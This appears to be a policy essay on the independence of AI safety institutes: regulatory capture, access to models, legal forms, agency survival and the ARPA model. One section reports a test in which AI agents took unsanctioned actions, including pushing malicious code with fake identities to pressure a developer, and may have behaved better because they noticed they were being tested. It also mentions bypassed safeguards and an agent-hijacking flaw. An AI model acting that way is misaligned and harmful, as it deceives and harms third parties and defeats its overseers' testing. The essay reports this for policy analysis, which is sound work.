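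Stigler's and Selznick's accounts both involve some kind of exchange, but James Kwak's does not. In a 2013 chapter on the 2008 financial crisis, Kwak argued that regulators took on bankers' views partly because they saw bankers as people like themselves, admired their success and knew them socially. This kind of influence matters most when the evidence is hard to interpret, as it often is in AI. If a model behaves badly in one test out of a hundred, a tester who trusts the company's researchers may accept their explanation too quickly.

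Accusations of capture are easy to make, so Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a standard of proof in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), which includes Kwak's chapter. An accuser should say what the public interest requires, then show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest and that the industry acted deliberately to cause the shift. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture, where the public still benefits from the regulator, from strong capture, where it would be better off without one.

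### The terms of access

The UK institute's access to models began with the pledges companies made in 2023. In April 2024, the UK and US governments agreed to develop tests together and consider exchanging staff. That August, the US institute signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, which gave it access to major new models before and after release. It planned to work with the UK institute to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

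The Trump administration has since renegotiated the 2024 agreements to match its priorities, according to MeriTalk. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced that the center signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. The center can test these companies' models before and after release, and Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* notes that developers may provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed. This helps testers measure dangerous abilities but doesn't help outsiders learn the results.

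A month later, on 2 June, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order that created a separate route for models with advanced cyber abilities. A developer can ask whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides using classified tests. The developer can then give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", whom it chooses together with the government. Access comes with conditions on confidentiality, intellectual property and nondisclosure. The order does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval.

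| Arrangement | What testers get | What reaches the public |
|---|---|---|
| UK institute, from 2023 | Access before release, if the company agrees | Findings the institute considers safe and appropriate to share |
| US agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, 2024 | Access before and after release; joint research | Reports on two models, written with the UK institute, in late 2024 |
| US agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, 2026 | Access before and after release, sometimes with weaker safeguards | Little about American frontier models since the June halt in publishing |
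| US voluntary review, 2026 | Up to 30 days before release to other partners | Nothing as a rule, since the tests are classified |

Officials shortened the review period while drafting the order. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, says the May draft allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials wanted 14. Trump refused to sign that draft because he thought it might weaken America's lead in AI. The Next Web describes the 90-day review as mandatory, but BGR describes 90 days only as a limit on access, so it is unclear whether companies avoided a binding requirement.

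Companies may not feel entirely free to decline under the final order either. A legal commentary on Mondaq argues that taking part could become nearly compulsory in practice, because a company that declines risks bad publicity and questions about national security. The secrecy can also work against companies. WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's site, notes that the government will share its assessments with developers only "as appropriate", sets itself no deadline for replying and gives them little chance to contest a decision.

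### How the White House interrupted British testing

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 only to approved partners on 1 September 2026, without first letting the UK institute test it. This was the first time Anthropic had excluded the institute from its pre-release testing, and it gave similar American organisations access, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), which draws on the Financial Times.

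The likely reason emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) relays a senior official's explanation that the companies were American and that the policy applied to every new frontier model. The administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners got the models. A British official confirmed the request.

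Two days before Politico's report, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) called the request the institute's second blow in a month. According to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), the Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had changed its mind and that companies could again share models with Britain before release.

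*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption in access at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. It was longer for Anthropic's models, because Mythos 5.1 had been in use for almost six weeks by the time of the reversal. Renewed access came too late for the institute to test that model before release.

The institute published a damaging report about Mythos 5 four weeks before the Mythos 5.1 launch. No public evidence connects the two events, though the timing might look like retaliation. The White House request also covered OpenAI, and Anthropic kept investigating the earlier incident with the institute.

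The episode is better evidence of a different weakness, which is that an institute that depends on foreign companies also depends on their government. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) had reported in July that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic had good reason to agree to requests, since the Commerce Department had forced it to withdraw two models in June. Theories of capture usually assume that a regulator fears the industry, but the UK institute now has to worry about the White House too, and British ministers may be reluctant to let it publish something that would offend an American president.

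### People who have worked on both sides

Many of the people who can test frontier models learned to do so at the companies that build them. Jade Leung, the UK institute's former chief technology officer, came from OpenAI. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Paul Christiano, who became the US institute's head of AI safety in 2024, once led research at OpenAI on making models behave as people intend.

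People also move from government to AI companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the US institute's first director, joined Anthropic in 2025. That October, Rishi Sunak, whose government founded the UK institute, took advisory posts at Microsoft and Anthropic.

A tester who hopes to work for an AI company next year has a reason not to embarrass it. The tester may also have a reason to find as many flaws as possible, because AI companies hire people for that skill. The tester has less reason to publish them, since reporting them privately can also impress the company's engineers. Kwak's concern about a shared outlook is harder to test. Researchers who have moved between the same few employers may agree about which risks matter because they know the most, or because they have heard few other views.

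An institute that refused to hire from AI companies would lose many of the best candidates. It could instead hire them and bar them from testing their former employer's models, but because there are so few frontier developers, this would keep some of its most useful people off important work. Company ties can also lead to someone losing their job. The American director dismissed in April 2026 had past ties to Anthropic.

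### Why companies want better-funded testers

In October 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic were among more than 60 companies, universities and nonprofits that asked Congress to establish the US institute in law. In 2026, OpenAI again called for a stronger center. Companies do not usually campaign for more scrutiny, and Stigler's work on regulation gives reason to ask what they hoped to gain.

AI companies may support a bigger budget for a national testing body partly because a respected tester could help them argue against stricter rules from fifty states. Large companies can also spare engineers to work with testers, which a small competitor may find hard. But the public needs well-funded testers too, and a company may simply want skilled people to find its mistakes, so support for a bigger budget is weak evidence of capture. It would be more suspicious if a company asked for more money for voluntary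 testing while opposing any proposal to make testing compulsory.

Ministers have their own reasons to stay friendly with companies. On the day in February 2025 that Peter Kyle renamed the UK institute, his department announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. That July Kyle signed another with OpenAI, which covered public services and possible investment in data centres and promised more sharing of technical information with the institute. A minister who wants both the data centres and the information has two reasons to dislike a report that embarrasses OpenAI, and the institute's staff can see this without being told.

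Companies may also gain alternatives to public testers. On 29 September 2026, executives from six companies, including Google, Meta and Nvidia, signed an accord with Trump that calls for an independent outside auditor or evaluator to check their safety controls. The accord created no new legal duties, and Trump said AI companies should police themselves, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Outside audits could improve safety, but if companies can choose their evaluators, they could avoid using a public body whose reports they disliked.

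### Have the institutes softened their findings?

The best evidence against the charge is the report on Mythos 5, which the UK institute published on 4 August 2026. The institute ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, AI agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. The institute attributed 17 of these to Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several online identities to pressure the developer who had to approve it, but the developer refused.

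The institute named both models within about a week of finding the problem. It also listed its own mistakes: it had left internet access open, had not monitored the agents as they worked, and had used a faulty prompt that led some agents to believe they couldn't solve the task by permitted means. AISI added that the public could not buy the models in this form. These caveats put much of the blame on the institute, even if a suspicious reader might think they were there to protect the companies.

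On 23 October the institute and Anthropic published separate analyses. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic accepts that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people in nine of its 43 runs. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both sides found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models tested, but they disagreed about why newer models behaved better. Training might have improved, or the newer models might have realised they were being tested. The difference matters because in the second case the models could still misbehave outside a test. An institute afraid of losing access again would have had an easy excuse not to pursue that question.

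In May 2024 the institute reported that users could easily bypass the safeguards of all five models it had tested, but it identified the models by colour instead of name, so readers could not tell which company's model had done worst. Anonymity may have been a condition of the companies' cooperation, or the staff may have wanted to avoid a crude ranking based on early tests. The institute has since become more willing to name models, although it still depends on the companies.

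There is no public case of a company persuading the UK institute or the US center to delay or soften a finding. This offers only limited reassurance, because outsiders would be unlikely to learn of a test that staff decided not to run. Minutes showing which tests the institute considered and dropped would be much better evidence than its published reports.

The US center's halt in publishing comes closest to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard, because the public lost information and companies were spared embarrassment. It falls short because the standard also requires deliberate action by the industry, and nobody has shown that a company asked for the halt.

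The shorter review period has the opposite problem. Some industry officials did press for less time, and the government got 30 days instead of the draft's 90, but it is less clear that the public lost by this. Testers can find more in 90 days, but the longer wait would also delay hospitals and banks that want to use a new model to find weaknesses in their own systems. Even if industry pressure caused the change, this would be weak capture at most, since the government still gained a way to test models early.

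### The charge that "safety" helps to sell military AI

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute see a more basic problem than access. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), they argue that companies and "AI safety" groups have loosened the meaning of safety, and that this helps armed forces adopt AI too soon.

The argument starts with nuclear engineering. Chauncey Starr, who had worked on the Manhattan Project, held that nobody can call a technology safe until society has decided how much risk it will accept. He suggested an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the risks of everyday life, and a far lower target for designers. He thought that in a democracy, experts should measure the risk and let others set the limit.

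No such limit exists for advanced AI. Khlaaf and West argue that AI developers have filled the gap themselves, using a supposed arms race with China and speculative dangers to justify moving fast. Developers have also borrowed terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" from older fields and made them less demanding. A general who hears that a model has been red-teamed may assume that it meets the standards for a weapons system, but the testing may have consisted only of some people spending a few weeks trying to make it misbehave.

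The warning about vocabulary applies directly to public institutes, which use both terms. Testers who fail to break a model in a thousand hours haven't shown that it fails rarely enough to help choose military targets. Khlaaf and West's account of motives is less convincing as a description of the UK institute, because its directors' letter to the prime minister expressed doubts about current safety techniques, which was a poor way to promote military AI.

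Defenders of voluntary access can also point to practical results. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the UK institute with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that staff at the US center had found a way to take over sessions of its ChatGPT Agent that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, which made users safer whatever the company's reasons for cooperating.

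This reply shows that voluntary testing is useful, but Khlaaf and West could accept that and keep most of their argument. Fixing one flaw does not show how many others remain, or whether the model is safe enough for a particular job. OpenAI also chose to publicise this case, and companies have less reason to announce a flaw they decided not to fix.

### What an institute might do with less access

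An institute can reduce its dependence by working on things that companies can't withhold. It can test models that anyone can download, as the UK institute did with Kimi K3. It can also build tools such as Inspect, the UK institute's free software for running evaluations, which several other countries' institutes already use.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri go further, suggesting that the UK institute support Britain's AI assurance industry, the firms that check AI systems for customers. The government has estimated that this industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. The institute would help firms become trusted providers and help public bodies decide what checks to buy. Cavanaugh and Camilleri acknowledge that this goes beyond the institute's present remit as a security research body and would need a political decision.

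The plan would make the institute less vulnerable to a refusal from Anthropic or the White House. But it would also give the institute an industry to promote, and some of that industry's customers would be the companies whose models the institute tests. If a British assurance firm approved a model that the institute then found to be dangerous, publishing the result would damage a business the institute had helped build.

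## What a law protects that an executive decision does not

An AI safety institute without a founding law can't make a company hand over a model, and it can't stop a minister from changing its purpose. A law could oblige developers to cooperate and require ministers to win a vote before rewriting the institute's remit. How much it helps depends on the body's legal form and on what the law specifies.

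### Five legal forms

Public bodies range from a team inside a ministry, which has no legal existence of its own, to an organisation that several countries set up by treaty. The table shows who can usually change each kind of body, and how.

| Legal form | Purpose | Head | Budget | Existence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team in a ministry | Minister, by instruction | Minister or senior official, by reassignment | Minister, within the department's total | Minister, by announcement |
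| Body under an executive order | President, by a new order | President or department head, by dismissal | Legislature votes the money; the department often divides it | President, by revoking the order; legislature, by refusing money |
| Body named in a statute | Legislature, by amending the act | Usually the president or a minister | Legislature, in each budget | Legislature, by repeal |
| Independent commission | Legislature, by amending the act | President or minister appoints for fixed terms and traditionally needs a reason to dismiss | Legislature, or fees from industry | Legislature, by repeal |
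| Treaty organisation | Member states, by amending the treaty | Member states, by vote | Member states, through contributions | Member states, by agreement; any of them can leave |

The main difference is how many people have to agree to a change. A minister can redirect a ministry team in an afternoon, but changing a statute requires the legislature's consent. At the International Atomic Energy Agency, an amendment to the founding treaty takes effect only after two thirds of the member states accept it.

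A powerful member can still get its way in a treaty organisation without amending the treaty. In 2002 the US campaigned to remove José Bustani, the head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Member states dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. An international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful, but by then the organisation had a new head.

A statute also gives less protection in Britain than in the US. An American bill has to pass two chambers and usually needs the president's signature, while a British government with a majority in the Commons can normally pass the laws it wants. The Public Bodies Act 2011 let ministers abolish, merge or alter listed bodies by order if Parliament approved each order.

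### Where the AI bodies fit

The UK institute has the weakest legal form. It is a team in the Cabinet Office, and Peter Kyle changed its name and Andy Burnham changed its department without needing a vote in Parliament.

The US center is only slightly more secure. It began under President Biden's executive order and survived President Trump's repeal of that order because the Commerce Department could keep it going on its own authority. A commerce secretary could use the same authority to close the center without Congress. Abolishing NIST, its parent agency, would require an act of Congress because NIST was founded by statute.

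The EU AI Office's work has more legal protection than the office itself. The European Commission created the office by its own decision and could reorganise it the same way. But the AI Act gives the Commission duties over general-purpose models, and dropping those duties would require a new law approved by both the European Parliament and the member states' governments.

Korea's institute comes closest to being named in a statute. The AI Basic Act sets out the institute's tasks, which a minister can't rewrite alone. However, the act only permits the science minister to run such an institute, so a hostile minister might be able to let it lapse without going back to the legislature.

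### How long American agencies last

Herbert Kaufman's book *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) compared the agencies that existed in 1923 with those of 1973 and found that only 27 of 421 had ended. This made agencies look almost permanent, but the comparison left out every agency that began after 1923 and closed before 1973.

Later researchers followed agencies from their creation. *Agencies by Presidential Design* (Howell and Lewis, 2002) sorted 425 federal agencies from 1946 to 1995 by how they began.

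| How the agency began | Number | Average years it lasted | Share with fixed terms for appointees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislation | 180 | 17.6 | 31% |
| President's executive order | 43 | 8.8 | 0% |
| Order from a department or agency head | 172 | 12.1 | 0% |
| Reorganisation plan | 30 | 18.6 | 10% |

The averages are too low, because many agencies were still running when the data ended, but they allow a rough comparison of the groups. The last row covers agencies created by presidential plan. Until the 1980s, a president could send Congress a plan for a new agency, and the plan took effect unless Congress objected in time. The Environmental Protection Agency began this way. These agencies had no founding act, yet they lasted as long as agencies that had one. This suggests that Congress's consent matters more than the form it takes, although 30 agencies are a small sample.

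Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, found that 250 of the 423 agencies created between 1946 and 1997 had ended by 1997. An agency with a founding statute was 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to last 15 years than one created by the president or a department, and 20 to 30 points more likely to last 50.

Other features also predicted a longer life. An agency that could avoid the White House's normal review of its budget had close to a 60 percent chance of lasting fifty years, compared with 20 percent for the rest. Agencies whose heads had fixed terms had about a 35 percent chance, compared with 25 percent for those whose heads did not. Boards and commissions ended sooner than agencies with a single head unless their members had fixed terms and came from both parties.

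Lewis also estimated how each feature changed the risk that an agency would end in a given year. A founding statute multiplied the risk by about 0.54, and a change in the president's party since the agency's creation multiplied it by about 1.65. The product, which Lewis does not calculate, is about 0.9. By these estimates, a statutory agency under a president from the other party faced almost as much risk as an agency without a statute whose founding party still held the White House.

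These results may not apply to AI safety institutes, which are largely research institutions, because Lewis left research institutions out of the data. Lewis also did not count an agency as ended if it was only renamed or moved, so the US center, now on its third name, would count as a single surviving agency however much its work had changed. When an agency did end, another almost always took over its functions. Survival is therefore a poor measure of mission drift, though closing a body does end its mission unless another body takes it over.

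### Do laws protect agencies, or do popular agencies get laws?

Agencies created by statute may last longer because repeal is difficult. They may also last longer because a proposal that can win a majority in Congress already has many supporters, who would defend the agency even without a statute.

Lewis leans towards a version of the second explanation, in which an agency that presidents can't easily steer tends to stay close to what the middle of Congress wants, so Congress has little reason to end it. The best evidence is that agencies with fixed terms and seats for both parties lasted longer, even though these features don't make an agency harder to abolish. The result for fixed terms is shaky because the estimate is only 1.3 times its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. Only 23 agencies were required to have seats for both parties.

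Lewis tried to rule out other causes by adjusting for an agency's size, its type of work and whether Congress and the president came from different parties when it began. But Lewis had no measure of how much support an agency had among the people it served, and acknowledged that one would have been ideal. That support probably explains some of the advantage of 20 to 30 points.

Howell and Lewis describe two agencies that show how support and law can interact. John F. Kennedy created the Peace Corps, which sends American volunteers abroad, by executive order after Republicans had dismissed the idea as a "juvenile experiment". By the time Congress considered a founding act, the corps had 362 staff in Washington and 600 volunteers in eight countries. Closing it would have meant a fight, and Congress passed the act. Franklin Roosevelt's wartime committee against racial discrimination in the defence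 industries also began by executive order. A bill to establish it in law and give it stronger powers never made it through a congressional committee, and the agency closed in 1946 after Congress cut off its money.

An AI institute, especially in Britain, might protect itself better by becoming useful to many people than by getting a founding act. Lewis cites Moe and Caldwell's argument that governments in parliamentary systems protect a policy by spreading its benefits widely and helping the beneficiaries organise. If hospitals, banks and other countries' institutes relied on the UK institute's tests, a minister who cancelled the tests would face many complaints.

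### What a statute does not stop

The Office of Technology Assessment advised Congress on science under a 1972 act. In 1995 a new Republican majority stopped funding it, and it closed that September. Congress has never repealed the act, so the office still exists in law.

Vacancies can have a similar effect. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees who have lost their jobs, needs at least two of its three members to decide a case. From January 2017 to March 2022 it had too few, and more than 3,000 appeals piled up even though its mandate had not changed.

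Officials can also read a law narrowly, and even a guaranteed source of money depends on officials who are willing to ask for it. When Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, it funded the bureau from the "combined earnings" of the Federal Reserve to keep it out of annual budget fights. In November 2025, Justice Department lawyers argued that "earnings" meant profits and that the Federal Reserve, which had been making losses, therefore had no money for the bureau. A federal judge rejected this reading the following month.

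Finally, a later legislature can amend the law, as Congress did in 2024 when it told the nuclear regulator to be more efficient, and as the EU did when it postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems.

In 2024 the Senate commerce committee approved a bill to establish the US center, then called an institute, in law. The House science committee approved another, which would have named it the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability, so legislators were ready to drop "safety" from the name before Trump returned to office. Neither bill reached a floor vote. If either had become law, no commerce secretary could have abolished the center alone. But a short founding act would not have stopped the director's dismissal in April 2026, filled the vacancy after July or raised the budget above $10 million. It would have prevented the halt in publishing only if it had required the center to publish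 and let somebody enforce that requirement.

For a government with a secure majority, a statute mostly adds delay and publicity. In Britain, if the institute's four original priorities had been in law, Kyle would have needed an act of Parliament to drop bias as a subject of its work. With Labour's majority he would probably have got one, but he would have had to explain to MPs why the change was necessary, and critics could have proposed amendments.

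### Who can dismiss the head of an agency

For ninety years Congress could also protect an American agency by putting a commission in charge and allowing the president to remove commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement for the FTC in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935).

On 29 June 2026 the court overruled that decision six to three, as the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains. Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, an FTC commissioner, despite the restriction. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for the majority that the Constitution gives all executive power to one president, who must be able to dismiss anyone who exercises it. The FTC makes binding rules, judges cases and sues companies, so its commissioners exercise that power. Similar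 protections at dozens of other commissions now look weak.

In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the court made an exception for the Federal Reserve, upholding its governors' protection against dismissal because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition". Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting in *Slaughter*, asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be exempt from the rule. She also thought the founders' views on dismissal were much less settled than Roberts claimed.

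Under the ruling, if Congress gives an AI safety body more power over companies, it also gives the president more control over that body. The court held that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a mandate from Congress "against private parties". A regulator that can keep a model off the market plainly does this, so Congress probably can't protect its head from removal by the president.

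A center that only tests models with companies' consent has a better argument, since it orders nobody to do anything, though that argument is untested. Roberts accepted that some offices have no executive power, but his examples were the courts and the central bank, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). The court also left open whether the president can directly dismiss officials whom department heads appoint, which may matter for the center's director.

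*Slaughter* weakens some of the older evidence too. Lewis's figures on fixed terms come from decades when people generally assumed those terms had legal force. A future commissioner with a seven-year term may stay only as long as the president wishes.

### Protection that does not depend on dismissal

The Congressional Research Service lists several tools that Congress still has. Congress can require Senate confirmation of an agency's head, which gives senators some influence over the choice. It can also bar a commission from acting without a minimum number of members, or require more than a bare majority for decisions.

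These rules suit a regulator better than a testing body. Preventing a commission from issuing regulations when it has too few members protects companies from hasty decisions. But if the same rule kept an AI institute from publishing, the public would miss its warnings, and a president could silence the institute by leaving seats empty. Congress could avoid this by reversing the rule, so that the institute had to publish its findings unless, say, four of its five members voted to withhold them. A president could still dismiss members over their votes, but would have to do it publicly.

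Rachel Barkow, a law professor, argued in "Insulating Agencies" (2010) that lawyers focus too much on whether agency heads can be fired, and that an agency's independence also depends on where its money comes from, whether its staff can move to and from the industry, and whether other agencies can overrule it. She stressed an agency's ability to produce and publish information that politicians can't ignore, because an agency that can show the public a danger can defend itself when companies complain to legislators.

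Barkow was mainly concerned with capture by industry, but most of these features would also help stop a president from redirecting an agency. The US center lacks nearly all of them. Its money comes through its department, White House officials can hold back its reports, and its staff can join the companies they test.

Another design would take the regulator out of government. In July 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* predicted that the industry and the administration might soon agree on a body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under a federal agency's supervision. A president can't simply dismiss the head of a private organisation. But the firms FINRA oversees also fund it, so a similar body for AI could limit the White House's influence while giving AI companies more sway over their own regulator.

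### What the American bills would put into law

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft law that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group complained the draft did too little about advanced AI. In July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan backed. The bill would require independent audits, incident reports and plans for managing catastrophic risk, with heavier duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

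By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

Legislators then proposed more ambitious bills. In November Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published the outline of a broader bill (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), which became a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act, and Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with a system of evaluations and the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

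| Bill | What it would add to the shared design |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as Trahan revised it | The fewest requirements, with no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | A licence before a developer can release an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for models' unintended harm to others, and a power to limit how fast capabilities grow |

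All three would give the government a power over advanced models that a later president couldn't abolish alone. That is a large change from the export order of June 2026, when the commerce secretary had to use a law meant for other purposes. They would have less effect on how officials use the power. The Commerce Department also promotes American business, so a regulator there would work under a secretary with reasons to favour companies. After *Slaughter*, Congress probably couldn't solve this by restricting the president's power to fire the regulator's head.

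The bills also leave the US center's future uncertain. A new regulator in the same department could absorb the center, rely on its tests or duplicate them. To preserve the center's original purpose, Congress would have to specify in law which risks the testers must examine, including loss of control, and what they must publish.

### The missing British bill

Before the UK government removed "safety" from its AI institute's name, it promised to establish the institute in law. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* says that ministers planned to consult "shortly" on binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models. Putting the institute on a statutory footing was meant to strengthen its voluntary work with developers.

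In July 2025 an MP asked whether the government still planned to give the institute statutory powers. Feryal Clark, then a junior minister, pointed to existing regulators and did not mention the promise. Lloyd also pointed to existing regulators that October.

Pressure grew again after the incidents of summer 2026. In September Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a new body to oversee the whole AI supply chain (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). In November the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including no statutory power to get access to models, no compulsory incident reports and no power to stop a release.

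The MPs praised the institute's work but pointed out that it is "not a regulator". They wrote that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access to models before release, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety. They also wanted to protect that cooperation and the institute's access to talent. The easiest way to add the new powers while protecting both is to give those powers to a separate regulator and leave the institute to do the science.

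Other proposals divide the work differently. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* favours a technical body that is independent of ministers and has no regulatory powers. ControlAI, a campaign group, wants the AI Security Institute to become the regulator and license developers. This would keep all the expertise in one place, so the people deciding on a licence would understand the tests. But a minister who gained influence over that body would have influence over both the evidence and the decision.

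Burnham has since moved closer to the committee's position. His four principles, set out on 30 November, include rapid reporting of incidents and independent experts who might work inside AI companies. Byrne, who chairs the committee, told him that they echoed its report. Willing companies could follow these principles without a law, but making an unwilling company comply would require a penalty, which the institute cannot impose.

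A British law would also have limits that an American one would not. The committee noted that American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models, beyond the reach of British courts. Parliament could make access for testers a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a company might then delay its British launch, and the White House could again ask American companies to wait.

### The case for staying without a law

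The best argument for an executive body is speed. Rishi Sunak's government announced a taskforce in April 2023 and had an institute by November. Parliament had still not passed the promised statute at the end of 2026. Hashim and colleagues report a similar contrast in the US. In early December the White House's new AI force gave developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors, while most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not start until 18 months after Congress passed it.

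Waiting can also produce a better law. At the start of summer 2026, legislators planned to override state laws, but by the end of the year they had three bills that left the stronger state laws in place. If Congress had acted in June, it might have enacted much weaker rules, and the companies that benefited would have resisted changing them. Waiting could just as easily produce a worse law after the next election.

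Flexible hiring is a weaker reason than it seems for creating a body by executive decision instead of by law. A team in a ministry can start recruiting at once, but it has to follow the ministry's rules on pay and contracts unless someone grants an exception. A legislature can write exceptions into a founding act, as Parliament did for the research agency ARIA.

The concern that companies would place less trust in a body that can punish them is harder to dismiss. The UK institute has tested models with their misuse filters switched off, and a company may hesitate to give such models to a body that could fine it. Its lawyers would want to approve each exchange, and its engineers would volunteer less information. But trust did not get the institute access to Mythos 5.1 before its launch. The EU AI Office can now compel cooperation, and its experience will provide the first good evidence on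 whether companies share less under these conditions.

An executive body can also change its focus when the technology changes, whereas a legislature might take years to update a list of required tests. Broader wording in the law would last longer, but it would also permit drift. If Parliament had given the institute the single duty in its founding paper, to minimise surprise from advances in AI, Kyle could have dropped bias from its focus without breaking the law.

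A legislature can reduce this problem by writing only a few things into law, such as the duty to study loss of control, the duty to publish and the right of access to models, and leaving the choice of tests to the staff. The right of access would still change the institute's relationship with companies, even if a separate regulator handled all enforcement. Once that regulator could act on the institute's findings, companies would have the same reason to be guarded with the institute as with the regulator.

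## How ARIA and DARPA shield long research from politics, and where the shield fails

Unlike the UK institute, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has a founding act that limits ministers' power over it. ARIA funds research that will probably fail but would matter a great deal if it worked, and one of its programmes has dealt with AI safety since 2024. Its founders modelled it on the American agency now called the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which has funded such research since 1958. Both agencies have outlasted the governments that created them, but their research has changed direction several times, sometimes because politicians wanted it to and sometimes because staff changed their minds.

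### How the model works

People call the design the ARPA model, after DARPA's original name. Most research funders invite proposals, ask other scientists to score them, and pay for the best. Under the ARPA model, a programme manager (ARIA's term is programme director) chooses a technical goal, finds people to work towards it, and stops paying those who aren't making progress. Managers usually come from a university or a company and leave after a few years. ARIA typically appoints them for three years, with a possible two-year extension, according to its *Term-limited by design* (2026).

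| Part of the model | What it does for the research | Protection against political change |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed terms for managers | Forces quick decisions and brings in new ideas | Almost none |
| Wide discretion | Lets one person start or stop a project within days | Strong, as long as politicians don't choose the managers |
| No need for reviewers' agreement | Lets unusual ideas get money | None |
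| Freedom from procurement rules | Speeds up contracts | None |
| Small staff | Removes layers of approval | None; a small body is easy to close |
| Tolerance of failure | Lets managers try unlikely ideas | Some |

Managers' discretion protects research because a minister who dislikes a project has no committee to pressure and no routine approval to withhold. But it also gives a great deal of power to whoever appoints the managers. Tolerance of failure helps when a newspaper or an opposition party finds a failed project, since the agency can reply that it expected most projects to fail.

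The other parts mainly save time. Procurement rules make public bodies advertise contracts and compare bids, and an agency without them can hire a laboratory in weeks. It can change laboratories just as fast if a new government wants different work. Freedom from peer review, however, changes which ideas get funded. Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney found that managers at the American energy agency ARPA-E tended to favour proposals that divided the reviewers, especially if at least one reviewer was enthusiastic. Such a project has fewer scientists to defend it when a politician calls it a waste of money.

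Fixed terms may even make it easier for politicians to redirect an agency. The forest rangers Herbert Kaufman studied were hard to redirect because they had spent their careers together and believed in the Forest Service's work. ARPA-style agencies deliberately prevent such long shared careers. A British government can serve for five years, long enough for nearly every programme director to be replaced without a dismissal.

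### What the 2022 Act protects

The UK's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022* gives ARIA broad functions. It can do or pay for research in any science, including the social sciences, and develop and publish the results. It can fund work through grants, loans, prizes or investments in companies, including abroad. It only has to "have regard to" the desirability of benefiting the UK through economic growth, scientific innovation or a better quality of life. The Act also lets ARIA give particular weight to research with a high risk of failure. In its explanatory notes on the bill, UK Parliament expected even failed projects to produce useful by-products.

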